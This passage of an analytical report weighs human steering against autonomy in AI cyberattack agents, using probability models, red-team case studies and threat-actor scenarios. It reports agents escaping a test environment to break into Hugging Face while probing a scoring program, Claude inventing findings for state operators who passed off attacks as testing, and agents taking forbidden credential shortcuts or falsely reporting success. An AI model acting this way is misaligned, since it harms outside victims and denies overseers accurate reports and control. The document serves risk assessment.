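TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* lists similar failures from the International AI Safety Report 2026. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in. The report concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks alone. Some later models can, at least on practice networks, as the Astra models' results on Zero Energy show. A person might still fix these failures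 in a weaker agent.

A bigger budget can sometimes substitute for a person. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that, on two of its ranges, multiplying the budget by a given factor added roughly the same amount of progress each time. At the prices quoted earlier, an hour of a professional penetration tester's time costs $60, which would buy about 70 million tokens from Claude Opus 4.5. A fair test of whether a person is worth adding would increase the unaided agent's budget by what the person costs.

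### A simple model of rescuing and spoiling

A small calculation shows how the same person could help one agent and harm another. It is an illustration, not an estimate from data. Suppose an attack consists of several steps, and the agent alone succeeds at each with probability *p*. A person watching rescues a step that would have failed with probability *r*, and spoils a step that would have succeeded with probability *h*. The chance that a steered step succeeds is then

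*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

The first term covers steps that the agent gets right and the person doesn't spoil. The second covers steps that the agent gets wrong and the person saves. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is this number multiplied by itself once for each step. With ten steps, *r* at 0.5 and *h* at 0.05, the results are:

| Agent's success rate per step | Whole attack, alone | Whole attack, steered |
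|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 22% |
| 91% | 39% | 39% |
| 98% | 82% | 54% |

The person is equally skilled in every row. Steering doubles the weakest agent's success rate because that agent fails often, which gives the person many failures to fix. The best agent rarely fails, so the person's occasional bad interventions cause more failures than their good ones prevent.

Steering helps when (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *ph*, that is, when *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *h*). With these values the limit is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. The limit doesn't depend on the number of steps, but choosing wrongly whether to steer does more harm with each added step. In a 30-step attack, the 98% agent would succeed 55% of the time alone and 16% of the time with this person.

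The limit is strict when the agent is good. If the agent succeeds at 98% of steps and the person can rescue half of the rest, steering helps only if the person spoils fewer than about 1% of the good steps. A person who questions every unfamiliar command would probably spoil more than that.

The same formula applies to a whole task treated as a single step, and the studies offer some rough values for it. On the classroom exercises in *AutoPenBench*, the person rescued seven of the 16 tasks that the agent had failed and spoiled none of the six that it had solved. Six tasks are too few to show that spoiling is rare, since a true rate as high as 39% would still be consistent with seeing none. But even at that rate, steering would help any agent with a success rate below about 53%, and GPT-4o's was 27%.

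The agent that came second in the competition solved 12 of the 17 challenges alone, and steering rescued two of the five it failed. There is no figure for how many successes steering would have spoiled. If its developers had steered all 17 challenges with the same rescue rate, they would have solved more than the agent alone only if they spoiled fewer than two of its 12 successes. The people who built the agent could probably do that, but someone using it for the first time might not.

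Real attacks are more complicated than this model because agents often repair their own mistakes. One agent that Mamun and colleagues tested needed nine attempts at a single step. A person who stepped in after the third would have saved time but might not have changed the outcome. Steps also aren't independent, because an early wrong assumption can ruin several later steps, so one good correction is worth more than it is in the model.

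The rescue and spoiling rates probably also change as agents improve. The remaining failures are likely to be harder, so a person would rescue fewer of them. People may also learn to trust a strong agent and interrupt it less, which would reduce spoiling. These changes have opposite effects on the value of steering, so nobody can predict from the model when steering will stop being worthwhile.

### Is the agent's score a floor for the pair?

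An autonomous score is the least that a person and the agent should achieve together if the person can leave the agent alone and knows when to do so. That person can start the agent, do nothing else and get its score, so any help they give should only add to it. Some real users don't meet these conditions and may do worse than the agent alone.

The participants in RAND's original trial and in the university competition had only a chatbot, which stops after each answer and waits, so they couldn't leave it to work on its own. An agent's score therefore isn't the minimum to expect from people using a chatbot, even when the underlying model is the same. To count on matching that score, they would also need similar agent software, a similar budget and a model that doesn't refuse the work. In the competition, 91% of the refusals and similar safety blocks appeared in the logs of people with little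 AI experience, and Tang and colleagues say the autonomous agents didn't run into the same problem.

Knowing when to leave the agent alone is harder. An agent trying an unfamiliar approach may be getting nowhere, or it may have found a method the person hasn't considered, as Opus did when it reached the protected file without the credentials. The right choice also depends on the task. On one logic challenge in the competition, only one of the 12 agent configurations failed, compared with more than half of the human teams. On a cryptography challenge, eight configurations failed, compared with only 37% of the teams. A user who could recognize this difference beforehand would gain from working with an agent on the cryptography challenge and leaving it alone on the logic challenge.

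On practice targets, there is a way to avoid most of this difficulty. The user can let the agent finish and step in only if it fails, as the developers did with their five unsolved challenges. If the agent succeeds at a share *A* of the tasks and the person rescues a share *r* of its failures, the pair solves *A* + (1 − *A*)*r*, which can't be lower than *A*. The person could still have done better by running the agent again. The table below uses the same ten-step attack and assumes that each of two attempts is independent and starts from scratch:

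| Two attempts | Agent at 80% per step | Agent at 98% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both alone | 20% | 97% |
| First alone, second steered | 30% | 92% |
| Both steered | 39% | 79% |

With the weaker agent, the person should steer from the start. The stronger agent gets 82% from one run, and a second attempt raises that total whether or not a person steers it, but an unaided attempt raises it more. This comparison assumes that attempts are independent, which overstates the benefit of repeated attempts. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail in the same way each time, and only someone who can supply that skill will change the result.

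Waiting for the agent to fail before stepping in works less well on a live network, because defenders who notice the failed attempt may stop the attack before the person can take over. An agent may also falsely report success, so the user has to be able to check its results. Working alongside the agent, as the researcher did in AISI's cloud exercise, is less likely to spoil its work, but the two could still interfere with each other if they changed the same system.

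An autonomous score can serve as a minimum for a capable team that has the same agent and can choose when to intervene. People who score lower with the agent than it scores alone lacked one of these conditions or didn't make use of it, which the pooled studies by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest is common. The minimum can still hold for the best users, but the only way to find out whether it holds for typical users is to test people with the agent, including people who will interrupt it at the wrong moment.

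## What have experts achieved by steering models on real systems?

Security experts working with AI models have broken into some very well-defended products. In March 2026, a steered agent found two zero-days in Microsoft's SharePoint software. That spring, a research team and Claude Mythos Preview built an attack on the core of Apple's macOS in about five days. It is much less clear how much the steering added, because such projects rarely include a run in which the model works alone. However, AISI used both steered and unsteered methods on its own cloud platform, and both found the same serious attack. OpenAI's "expert-led" tests of GPT-6 Astra involved almost no steering, so they provide little evidence of its effect.

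OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how experts normally steer an agent that looks for software flaws. They direct its actions, have it build on their knowledge and ideas, point it at a part of the target they know well, and keep it out of dead ends. In the published projects, experts also check the model's claims and notice when something is wrong with the test itself.

### Choosing targets and leads

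SharePoint is software for sharing documents and running company intranets. Rapid7, an American security company, wanted an attack on it that would work without a login and let the attacker run commands on the server. The company planned to enter the attack in Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition.

Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55040* (2026) reports that in January, Rapid7 tried several publicly available models and different ways of using them, but found nothing it could build an attack on. In March, it found both of the flaws it needed. It reported them to Microsoft in May, and Microsoft fixed one in July and the other in August. The US government's cybersecurity agency added the first flaw to a list of flaws under active attack in August.

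SharePoint is so large that someone has to decide where to look. Rapid7's researchers read and reverse engineered some of the code themselves, then used what they learned to direct the agent. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63520* (2026), this helped the agent focus on leads that proved fruitful. Rapid7 concluded that full automation wouldn't have been enough, because the model too often produced questionable or wrong findings.

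By the time the attack worked, the agent had run for 120 hours over 24 days and made about 80,000 tool calls. The researchers had sent it 256 prompts in 96 sessions, so it made more than 300 tool calls per prompt. Rapid7 calls this "heavily prompted", but the steering was intermittent. If each session began with one prompt, the other 160 were follow-ups, or one for every 45 minutes of running time.

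However, the prompt count leaves out much of the experts' work. A researcher can name a promising part of SharePoint in seconds, but may have needed days of reading to identify it. Rapid7 also says it constantly reviewed the agent's results, but it doesn't report how many hours its staff spent on that or on their own code review.

The January work is a rough comparison because experts were steering then too, but their guidance didn't make up for the older models and the unfinished workflow. By March, Rapid7 had a newer release of its chosen model, better tools and an overview of how SharePoint fits together, some of which came from the January work. Any of these could explain the success. To isolate the effect of steering, Rapid7 would have needed to give the newer model the same overview and let it run by itself for another 120 hours.

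### Supplying context

A model can also find a promising flaw without being able to get any further. Calif, a security research team, attacked the macOS kernel, the central part of the operating system, on a computer with Apple's M5 chip. These computers have Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), a new protection against attacks that corrupt a program's memory. According to TechRadar's *'This work is a glimpse of what is coming'*, Calif's attack took five days, even though Apple had spent five years building MIE.

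Part of Calif's aim was to test what the best models can do when paired with experts. It reports that Mythos Preview found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types. Calif says MIE was harder for the model to bypass alone because it was new, and that human expertise helped with this step. That explanation is plausible, since Mythos had probably learned from many examples of common bugs but from few or no successful attacks on MIE.

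The division of labour may have been less clear, though. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) quotes a timeline in which Calif credits one of its researchers, Bruce Dang, with finding the bugs. Dang was presumably working with Mythos at the time, so the two accounts may describe the same event, but that makes it hard to tell who found what. Calif also says it discovered its route into the system by accident, so the five days are a poor guide to how long a second attempt on a similar target would take.

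Experts may have more to contribute on software that differs from a model's training material. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that models do best on software that resembles this material, such as major browsers and popular open-source projects. Industrial control systems and the software inside medical devices resemble it less. An engineer with years of experience on one of these systems could probably give a model information that its training material lacked.

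The rules of the job are another kind of context. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how ten experts at XBOW, a company that sells AI penetration testing, evaluated Mythos Preview. One expert said the model was closer to "just go and find something" than any earlier model. It rejected false alarms better than many predecessors, but it sometimes dismissed real flaws because the evidence didn't formally meet the criteria it had.

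XBOW also asked models whether scripts in a set of borderline cases were safe to run against a live website. Mythos was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Ziegler's team reviewed Mythos's reasoning and found it often defensible, because the model had applied the rules literally where XBOW cared about their intent. Ziegler concludes that Mythos needs precise prompts and an explicit threat model, which is a statement of the imagined attacker's abilities and goals. An expert can write both before the run starts, so this kind of help doesn't necessarily require steering.

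### Verifying claims

AISI's security exercise on its own cloud platform, published in July 2026, shows how much work it can take to check a model's claims. For two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for security mistakes in a staging copy of the platform, which had the same defences as the real one but no real data. The staff assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted to reach other people's data, gain extra permissions or steal credentials.

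| Method | Effort to set up | Person's role while the model worked | Found the five-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code review | Lowest | None | Not reported |
| Autonomous probing | Higher | None | Yes |
| Researcher driving the model | Highest | Approved each action and followed leads by hand | Yes |

The attack chained five steps to let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the problem.

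Both methods found this attack, so it provides no evidence that steering raised the chance of success. Steering may still have saved the researcher days, or the researcher may only have approved actions that the agent would have taken anyway. It's unclear which, because AISI doesn't report how long each method took, which one found the attack first, or whether the researcher already knew about the agent's result.

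The clearest difference between the methods was that source review produced a lot of noise, which took people a long time to sort through. Many of the reported issues were less serious than the model had claimed, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate trade-offs by AISI, and the platform already had protections elsewhere against others. AISI used a second model to filter some of the models' reports, but its engineers still had to check the results.

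Token prices alone understate the cost of source review because they leave out the time spent checking reports. Suppose a review produces 100 serious-looking reports and each takes half an hour to check. The checking would take 50 hours of skilled work. At the $60 an hour quoted earlier for penetration testers, that would cost $3,000, well above AISI's token bill for the entire project.

Autonomous probing was probably less noisy because the agent had to act on its ideas. If an agent reads a forbidden file, it has proved that the file is exposed, whereas a model that only reads the source code produces an untested claim. The test environment can therefore do part of the expert's job, but someone still has to build it, and AISI had to write an evaluation for this purpose.

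XBOW's results support this explanation. On its benchmark of flawed web applications, losing access to the running website lowered Mythos's performance more than losing access to the source code, even though the code contained enough information to find every flaw. XBOW has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software that gives models this kind of access. However, AISI, which has no such interest, reached a similar conclusion.

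Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* quotes Ziegler, who wrote that a model is "a brain without a body", as evidence that Mythos needs people. Axios takes the missing body to be a human, but in Ziegler's own article the body is mainly the software and live access that let the model test its ideas. The quotation is therefore weak evidence that Mythos needs an expert beside it.

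Axios has better evidence from other early users. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, found 75 bugs with the new models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, although that share fell as the company taught the models about its systems. Daniel Stenberg leads development of Curl, an open-source program for transferring data. Mythos found only one minor bug in Curl, along with several false alarms and another issue that the project considered insignificant.

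These experiences can differ even if the model is equally good in both cases. Suppose it examines 1,000 places in a program, detects 90% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless places. If the program has 30 flaws, the model will find 27 of them and raise about ten false alarms, so roughly a quarter of its reports will be wrong. If only one flaw is left, it will still raise about ten false alarms, so more than 90% of its reports will be wrong. Each real discovery therefore requires more checking when the target is already well defended.

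Cisco, which makes networking equipment, goes further, warning that a leading model's claims are wrong often enough to make "unreviewed output worthless". But its proposed remedy relies only partly on experts. Cisco got better results when it told models to make claims that could be checked and then to check them. Checking may therefore be the easiest of the experts' jobs to hand over to software, at least when a program can test the claim. The people who built a system still have to say whether a weakness in it is a deliberate compromise.

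### Correcting the test setup

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that, in "expert-led assessments", Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, meaning versions with strong protections against attack. It didn't explain what the experts had done, so a reader could easily have assumed that they had guided the model.

The system card, published two days later, describes the experts' role quite differently. They supervised the runs for safety and checked the results. OpenAI didn't allow them to give Astra specialist knowledge or ideas, or to influence the direction of its research. Astra was to get only minimal human interaction after an initial prompt stating the goal. These were essentially autonomous tests by the definitions used here, although OpenAI doesn't list the few interactions that did occur. The tests can't show what an expert would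 add to Astra, or whether an expert could help a weaker model that had got stuck.

Astra started with each target's source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. It also had web access and could delegate parts of a task to up to 64 subagents. In the browser test, it found several zero-days and, after 29 hours, combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox.

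The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. This intervention made the task harder and gave no hint about how to succeed. Without it, the result would have applied only to a version of the browser that ordinary people don't use.

The result is best described as two autonomous stages with one correction between them. The 41-hour total doesn't show how long Astra would have needed if it had started with the right version. It might have taken longer against the stronger protections, or saved time by not first building an attack for the weaker copy.

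In the operating system test, Astra found several zero-days and within 12 hours built a working attack that took it from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

These hours aren't comparable with Rapid7's 120. If Astra had run all 64 subagents for 12 hours, that would be 768 agent-hours, but OpenAI doesn't report how many it used. It also doesn't report how many runs failed, so the successes show that Astra could break into these targets but not how reliably. In Irregular's separate tests, which had no internet access, Astra didn't succeed against any fully hardened target.

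### Deciding when to stop

An agent may stop too early because it has reached its goal by a route that shouldn't count. Rapid7's agent took such routes several times, unexpectedly reusing administrator credentials, switching on debugging features and reading secrets, none of which the imagined attacker could have done. An automatic check for commands running on the server might have accepted these as successes, but the researchers rejected them and kept going.

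They could have built some of these limits into the test, for example by removing the credentials from the agent's environment, but only for shortcuts they had thought of beforehand. An expert watching the run can also recognise a shortcut that nobody expected.

An agent can also stick with a failing approach for too long. *Calif MIE, Part I* describes an August 2026 project in which an agent running Kimi K3, an open-weight model, worked on the same macOS bug that Calif had used. The agent's main target was a virtual machine running the same version of macOS. The account describes "no human steering of the technical choices" and compares the person's role to a reviewer's.

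Even so, the person did intervene, telling the agent in one message that "grinding won't help, think harder" and in another to "be smart with the read/write you have", meaning the memory access it had already gained. A program could have sent the first message after a certain number of failed attempts, but the second required someone to notice that the agent wasn't making the most of that access. Neither message specified exactly what to do, but a run that includes such messages isn't autonomous.

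Experts can also decide to stop a whole project. Rapid7's team tried several models in January and found no usable flaw. Returning in March with a newer model may have helped more than any single prompt, though the team couldn't have known in January how much better the next release would be.

A finished attack may also fail a stricter test. Rapid7 had a working chain of exploits before Pwn2Own Berlin, but its entry failed at the competition, and the company gives no reason. The flaws were real, since Microsoft later confirmed and fixed both.

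### Would the models have managed alone?

Companies are much more likely to publish a break-in than a month of fruitless searching. If 50 teams each had a 5% chance of a spectacular result, there would be a 92% chance that at least one team got one, and its account could make steering look far more dependable than it is. Rapid7, to its credit, described its failed January sprint. Schneier on Security raises the same problem about Mythos Preview's showcased discoveries. Without knowing how many false alarms the model produced, outsiders can't tell whether the published examples are typical.

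Bug counts are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds clear evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but says it is unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to measure the difference. Palo Alto's 75 bugs could partly reflect a more determined search than usual. An expert who steers such a search might get credit for flaws that an older tool would have found with the same effort.

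British officials have described the need for skilled users differently from Axios. In *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, Witts (2026) quotes Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, as saying the latest models are "democratizing" penetration testing within government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* describes weekly events at which teams used models to search the public code of nine departments. However, the organisers let the teams build their own tools and spread the methods that worked best. That suggests more people can now do this work, but not that they can do it without technical skill.

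The rapid change in models is the strongest reason to doubt that steering will stay necessary. Rapid7 considered expert guidance crucial during its project in early 2026. By August, after testing newer models, it thought they needed less expert guidance and checking, though it still expected experts to improve the results.

OpenAI's tests support the same conclusion. In spring 2026, Calif's experts, working with Mythos, took about five days to gain full control of a Mac from inside the system. A few months later, OpenAI's Astra gained similar control of an operating system within 12 hours, without anyone suggesting where to look. But OpenAI hasn't named the operating system, so outsiders can't judge whether it was as hard to attack as the Mac. Astra may also have used far more computing power.

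A fairer comparison would run a newer model alone on an old target, such as the version of SharePoint that Rapid7 attacked. This is now difficult to do well because Rapid7 published the technical details of the first flaw in August and promised those of the second within 30 days. A newer model might find the flaws by using those details, either from its training data or from a web search.

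## Which mode fits which threat actor?

A strong autonomous score matters most when the attacker is a novice, because an agent that works alone replaces the skill they lack. Expert-steered results matter most for skilled teams that need to get into one particular, well-defended target. Both kinds of result apply to skilled criminals, who can use agents either way. Autonomous results fit an agent acting without a malicious operator, because nobody is steering it. Attacks reported in 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern only partly, because state-linked groups have also run nearly unattended agents against many targets at once. An attacker's goal can therefore matter more than their skill in determining which mode fits.

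| Threat actor | Skill, time and money | Closest test | What that test would misstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Almost no skill, some spare time, perhaps a few hundred dollars | Autonomous, with a plain prompt and a model the novice can get | Leaves out finding a victim, avoiding detection and using the access |
| Skilled criminal or small group | Real skill but few hours, perhaps thousands of dollars | Autonomous on many ordinary targets, expert-steered on hard steps | Counts break-ins, not income |
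| Well-resourced state team | Many experts, months or years, a large budget | Expert-steered, against one hardened target | Understates what more people, time and intelligence could achieve |
| Agent with no malicious operator | No human skill, only the time and computing power of its run | Autonomous, on a task that doesn't call for an attack on outsiders | A solve rate shows whether the agent could attack, not whether it would |

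The sums of money are rough assumptions, not measurements.

### One target or any target

Suppose a group has ten experts who each spend 40 hours steering a model. If each target takes four hours and 60% of attacks succeed, the experts attack 100 targets and compromise 60. If the group instead ran unattended agents against 1,000 targets and only 20% of attacks succeeded, it would compromise 200.

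Steering has three times the success rate, but the autonomous agents break into more targets in total, 200 compared with 60. That suits a thief collecting card numbers, who doesn't much care which online shops they come from. A group that needs the designs of ten particular companies would get into about six of them by steering, using only 40 of its 400 hours, and about two with one agent run at each.

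The agents could try those ten companies again. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, which is better than one steered attempt. But repeated attempts on a well-defended target are rarely independent, and each one may alert the defenders.

The group could also combine the two methods by running the agents against all 1,000 targets, then spending the experts' 400 hours on 100 of the 800 that the agents failed to breach. Those would be harder than average, so the experts might get into 30% of them instead of 60%. The total would be 230, more than either method achieves alone. But the experts would also need time to check the agents' claims. If the agents falsely reported another 100 successes, there would be 300 reports to check, which would take 150 hours at half an hour each. The experts would then have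 time for only about 62 targets, and the total would fall to about 219.

A real campaign from autumn 2026 resembles the unattended part of this example. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a syndicated Reuters story, describes how Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched a hacker use agents to attack e-commerce sites in four countries. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, a success rate of roughly 8%. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 of tokens, or about $4 per attempt and $50 per success. At four hours per site, one expert working full-time would have needed more than two years to try them all.

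An 8% success rate would look poor in a test, but it was enough for an attacker who didn't much care which victims they hit. Some of the access may have been of little use. Deere, which makes farm equipment, told Reuters it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hack affected a standalone site that held only product support information. An attacker who specifically wanted either company's internal files would probably have considered these break-ins failures.

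### A novice

A novice can give an agent a goal, some spare time and a little money, but few useful corrections. Without the agent, a novice could break into almost no systems, so nearly all of the agent's autonomous success counts as uplift. That isn't true for an expert, who could achieve some of the same success alone.

RAND's rerun of its trial challenges comes close to testing this case, because the prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. RAND acknowledges that some non-technical people may still find it daunting to install and run Claude Code, but notes that a chatbot can help them do it. The FBI similarly warned in November 2026 that ARTEX, an open-source agent tool, lets attackers "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). This is a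 claim about what the tool makes possible, and the bureau's public summary doesn't describe a particular attacker who had no expertise.

The relevant score comes from a model that the novice can get and that will not refuse to help. AISI switched off the misuse safeguards for its Astra runs, so the perfect scores on Zero Energy overstate what a novice would achieve with the public versions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may be a better guide. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes a campaign in which neither GLM 5.2 nor DeepSeek's models refused to attack real organisations. AISI's estimate of how far such models trail the leading closed ones suggests that a novice may wait months rather than years for similar capability.

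Even a well-chosen test can overstate or understate the danger from novices. Testers give the agent a target and a clear finishing point, and they often leave out active defenders. A real novice has to find a victim, avoid getting caught and work out what to do with the access. But a hardened range is probably much harder to break into than a small company's neglected website, and a novice with an agent can try hundreds of websites. A low score on a hard range is therefore weak evidence that novices pose little danger.

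An expert-steered score would be a worse guide than an autonomous one to what a novice could do, because it reflects corrections that a novice couldn't make. A novice could send an agent as many prompts as Rapid7's researchers did and still make no progress, because they wouldn't know where to direct it or which of its findings to reject.

### A skilled criminal or small group

Skilled criminals know how to attack, but their time limits how many victims they can attack. An agent helps them most if it does the routine work while they handle the steps where it gets stuck. Autonomous and expert-steered scores are therefore both relevant, but neither measures how much money the attacks bring in.

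South Korean police announced a case of this kind on 26 October 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), seven suspects allegedly stole 8.2 million pieces of data from more than 90 organisations and used AI tools against 60 of them. The alleged ringleader, aged 32, had taught himself to hack and carried out mock attacks for a security company. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that other members of the group phoned and texted the victims' employees to press for payment.

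JoongAng also reports that the ringleader began using generative AI extensively in August and that this greatly expanded the operation. Neither newspaper dates the 60 AI-assisted attacks. If most came from August on, the group's pace must have risen sharply, since it had been active since September 2025. But Cybernews' *High risk, no reward* traces the group's use of AI back to September 2025. The published accounts also don't report whether the ringleader steered the tools closely or let them work on their own, so the case can't show which test would have better predicted his results.

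It does show that a successful break-in may earn little money. The group demanded a combined 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations. Only one reportedly paid, and it paid 300,000 won ($226). At that rate and payment size, even ten times as many threats would have earned the group less than $2,300. The arrests may have cut some negotiations short, but a model that doubled the number of break-ins would have done little to make them profitable.

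*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, describes a ransomware attack in which one person's agents broke through several layers of a company's defences. Unit 42 estimates that the same work would normally take human teams about two weeks. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* quotes an analyst who calls the attack a "human-directed intrusion", while Unit 42 says the attacker used AI to breach the network autonomously. Both descriptions can be right, because a person can choose the victim and negotiate the ransom while agents carry out the technical steps. The reported time of under ten hours probably leaves out the time the attacker spent preparing the agents.

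Unit 42 found that another operator, a Chinese-speaking security researcher, had tried to break into more than 460 targets, using an agent for some attacks and working by hand on others. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, chose flaws and tried to exploit them without further instructions, but got into none of its intended targets. Working by hand, the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

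The operator and the agent attacked different software, so their results aren't a fair comparison. The agent failed because its targets required a login or lacked a particular setting, and a person trying the same flaws would have run into the same obstacles. A person might have chosen better flaws, though, as the operator did elsewhere. The operator also spent several days on one government body in Malaysia and took more care to hide there, while the agent worked through a broad set of systems in China. This is roughly how one would expect a skilled attacker to divide the work. However, Unit 42 couldn't tell whether the operator had used a model to develop the manual attacks, so it's unclear whether the manual results count as expert-steered.

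Attackers can also put their skill into an agent before it runs. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* describes a framework, identified by Google, that someone had to build but that then researches software flaws and exploits them without an operator directing each step. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes another criminal operation that checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses in October and gave each a report in the same format. An expert-steered test would miss this earlier work because it records only what experts do during a run, and an autonomous test with the developer's standard tools would miss it too. The closest match would be an autonomous test in which experts may first build whatever tools they like.

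### A well-resourced state team

A state team can supply dozens of specialists, months of time, its own attack tools and intelligence from other sources. If it wants one particular ministry's files, a 20% success rate across 1,000 other networks doesn't help. Its experts need to get past the obstacle that stops the AI agent, so an expert-steered test against a hardened target comes closest to this kind of attack.

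However, the best-documented state-linked campaign relied much less on steering than this suggests. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. In September 2025, Anthropic found that the group was using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

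| Stage | What the operators did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Chose the targets and presented the work as legitimate testing | Very little |
| Exploring | Almost nothing | Mapped the targets' systems |
| Breaking in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) | Found a weakness, then developed and carried out the attack (1–4 hours) |
| Spreading | Reviewed stolen credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems | Tested the credentials and worked out what they opened |
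| Taking data | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) | Searched and sorted the data (2–6 hours) |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that the human operators contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. In the two stages with published times, the operators would account for about 1% to 14% of the combined time. The campaign-wide estimate presumably also covers work such as choosing targets.

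The true human share may have been higher, because Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude. If the operators spent a week studying a target beforehand or worked by hand with other tools, Anthropic would not have seen that work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that critics have also questioned the 80–90% figure. Still, Claude made thousands of requests at peak times, often several per second, which is far too fast for a person to have chosen each action.

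Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators refused or changed an attack. It does report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming credentials that didn't work. Someone had to check its results, and Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* says this checking slowed the campaign. The test closest to this campaign would be a series of autonomous runs with a short expert review between them. A fully autonomous run would leave out the checking, while a session in which an expert chose every lead would overstate the operators' contribution.

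In August and September 2026, suspected state attackers gave even less direction to an agent tool called Cairn. Help Net Security reports that they often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. They ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access to, or took data from, 10 of them. Unit 42 believes one person or a small team ran the Cairn campaign, and has moderate confidence that its purpose was to collect intelligence for China.

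The operators still made important choices. Seven of the organisations were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, and four worked on human rights or in civil society, so the selection doesn't look random. When a target resisted a cheaper model, the attackers appear to have tried again with a stronger one. In one operation, they also gave the agent network addresses and shared passwords collected beforehand. An autonomous test that starts with no credentials would understate what an agent can do with that help.

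The suspected spies got into 10 of 19 organisations, but that rate isn't comparable with the e-commerce hacker's 8%. They repeated some attempts and had inside information in at least one, and the two sets of targets probably weren't equally well defended. The accounts may also use different definitions of a breach.

Both espionage campaigns were broad. If a spy agency wants to learn about chip manufacturing, several companies may have useful information, so the agency can move on when one proves too difficult. That makes its position closer to the card thief's than to that of a team with one essential target. A strong autonomous score therefore matters for states too, even though they have plenty of experts.

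The case for expert-steered tests rests mainly on what experts working with models could do, not on attackers who have been caught. The clearest examples of experts and models defeating hardened products are still the SharePoint and macOS projects, which security companies published themselves. Comparable state operations may be rare, or investigators may not have found them. A small team working carefully against one target leaves far fewer traces than agents making several requests per second, so the public record probably understates how common expert steering is.

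A short expert-steered test could also understate a state team's chances. Rapid7's SharePoint project would have counted as a failure if it had ended in January 2026. A state team could keep working for years, try again with each new model, and use passwords or source code stolen in other operations.

### An agent with no malicious operator

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without an attacker directing them. According to Khaama Press, OpenAI said the agents escaped their testing environment and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems through exposed credentials and software flaws. In an investigation published that August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

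OpenAI set the agents' task and supplied the computing power, but nobody contributed attack skill or chose Hugging Face as a victim. That makes an expert-steered score almost irrelevant, and an autonomous score more useful because it measures whether an agent could complete such an attack without help.

A cyber range test doesn't measure whether an agent would attack without being asked, because the testers tell it to attack and permit every target within reach. Suppose that 8% of an agent's runs include an unrequested attack on an outside system and that 20% of those attacks succeed. In 1,000 runs, the agent would break into about 16 outside systems. An equally skilled agent that attempted such an attack in only 0.1% of runs would probably break into none. AISI's count of runs with unsanctioned action does measure this tendency, but it includes more than break-ins and comes from only one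 challenge, so it can't serve as a general rate.

A score for one agent could also understate what a large group can do. According to Outpost24's *Agentic AI Security Risks*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. The same article describes an Anthropic evaluation in which a model scanned about 9,000 targets before compromising an application on the internet. A human attacker might have given up or worried about getting caught, but an agent may continue until its budget runs out, so a test with a small budget could miss the attack.

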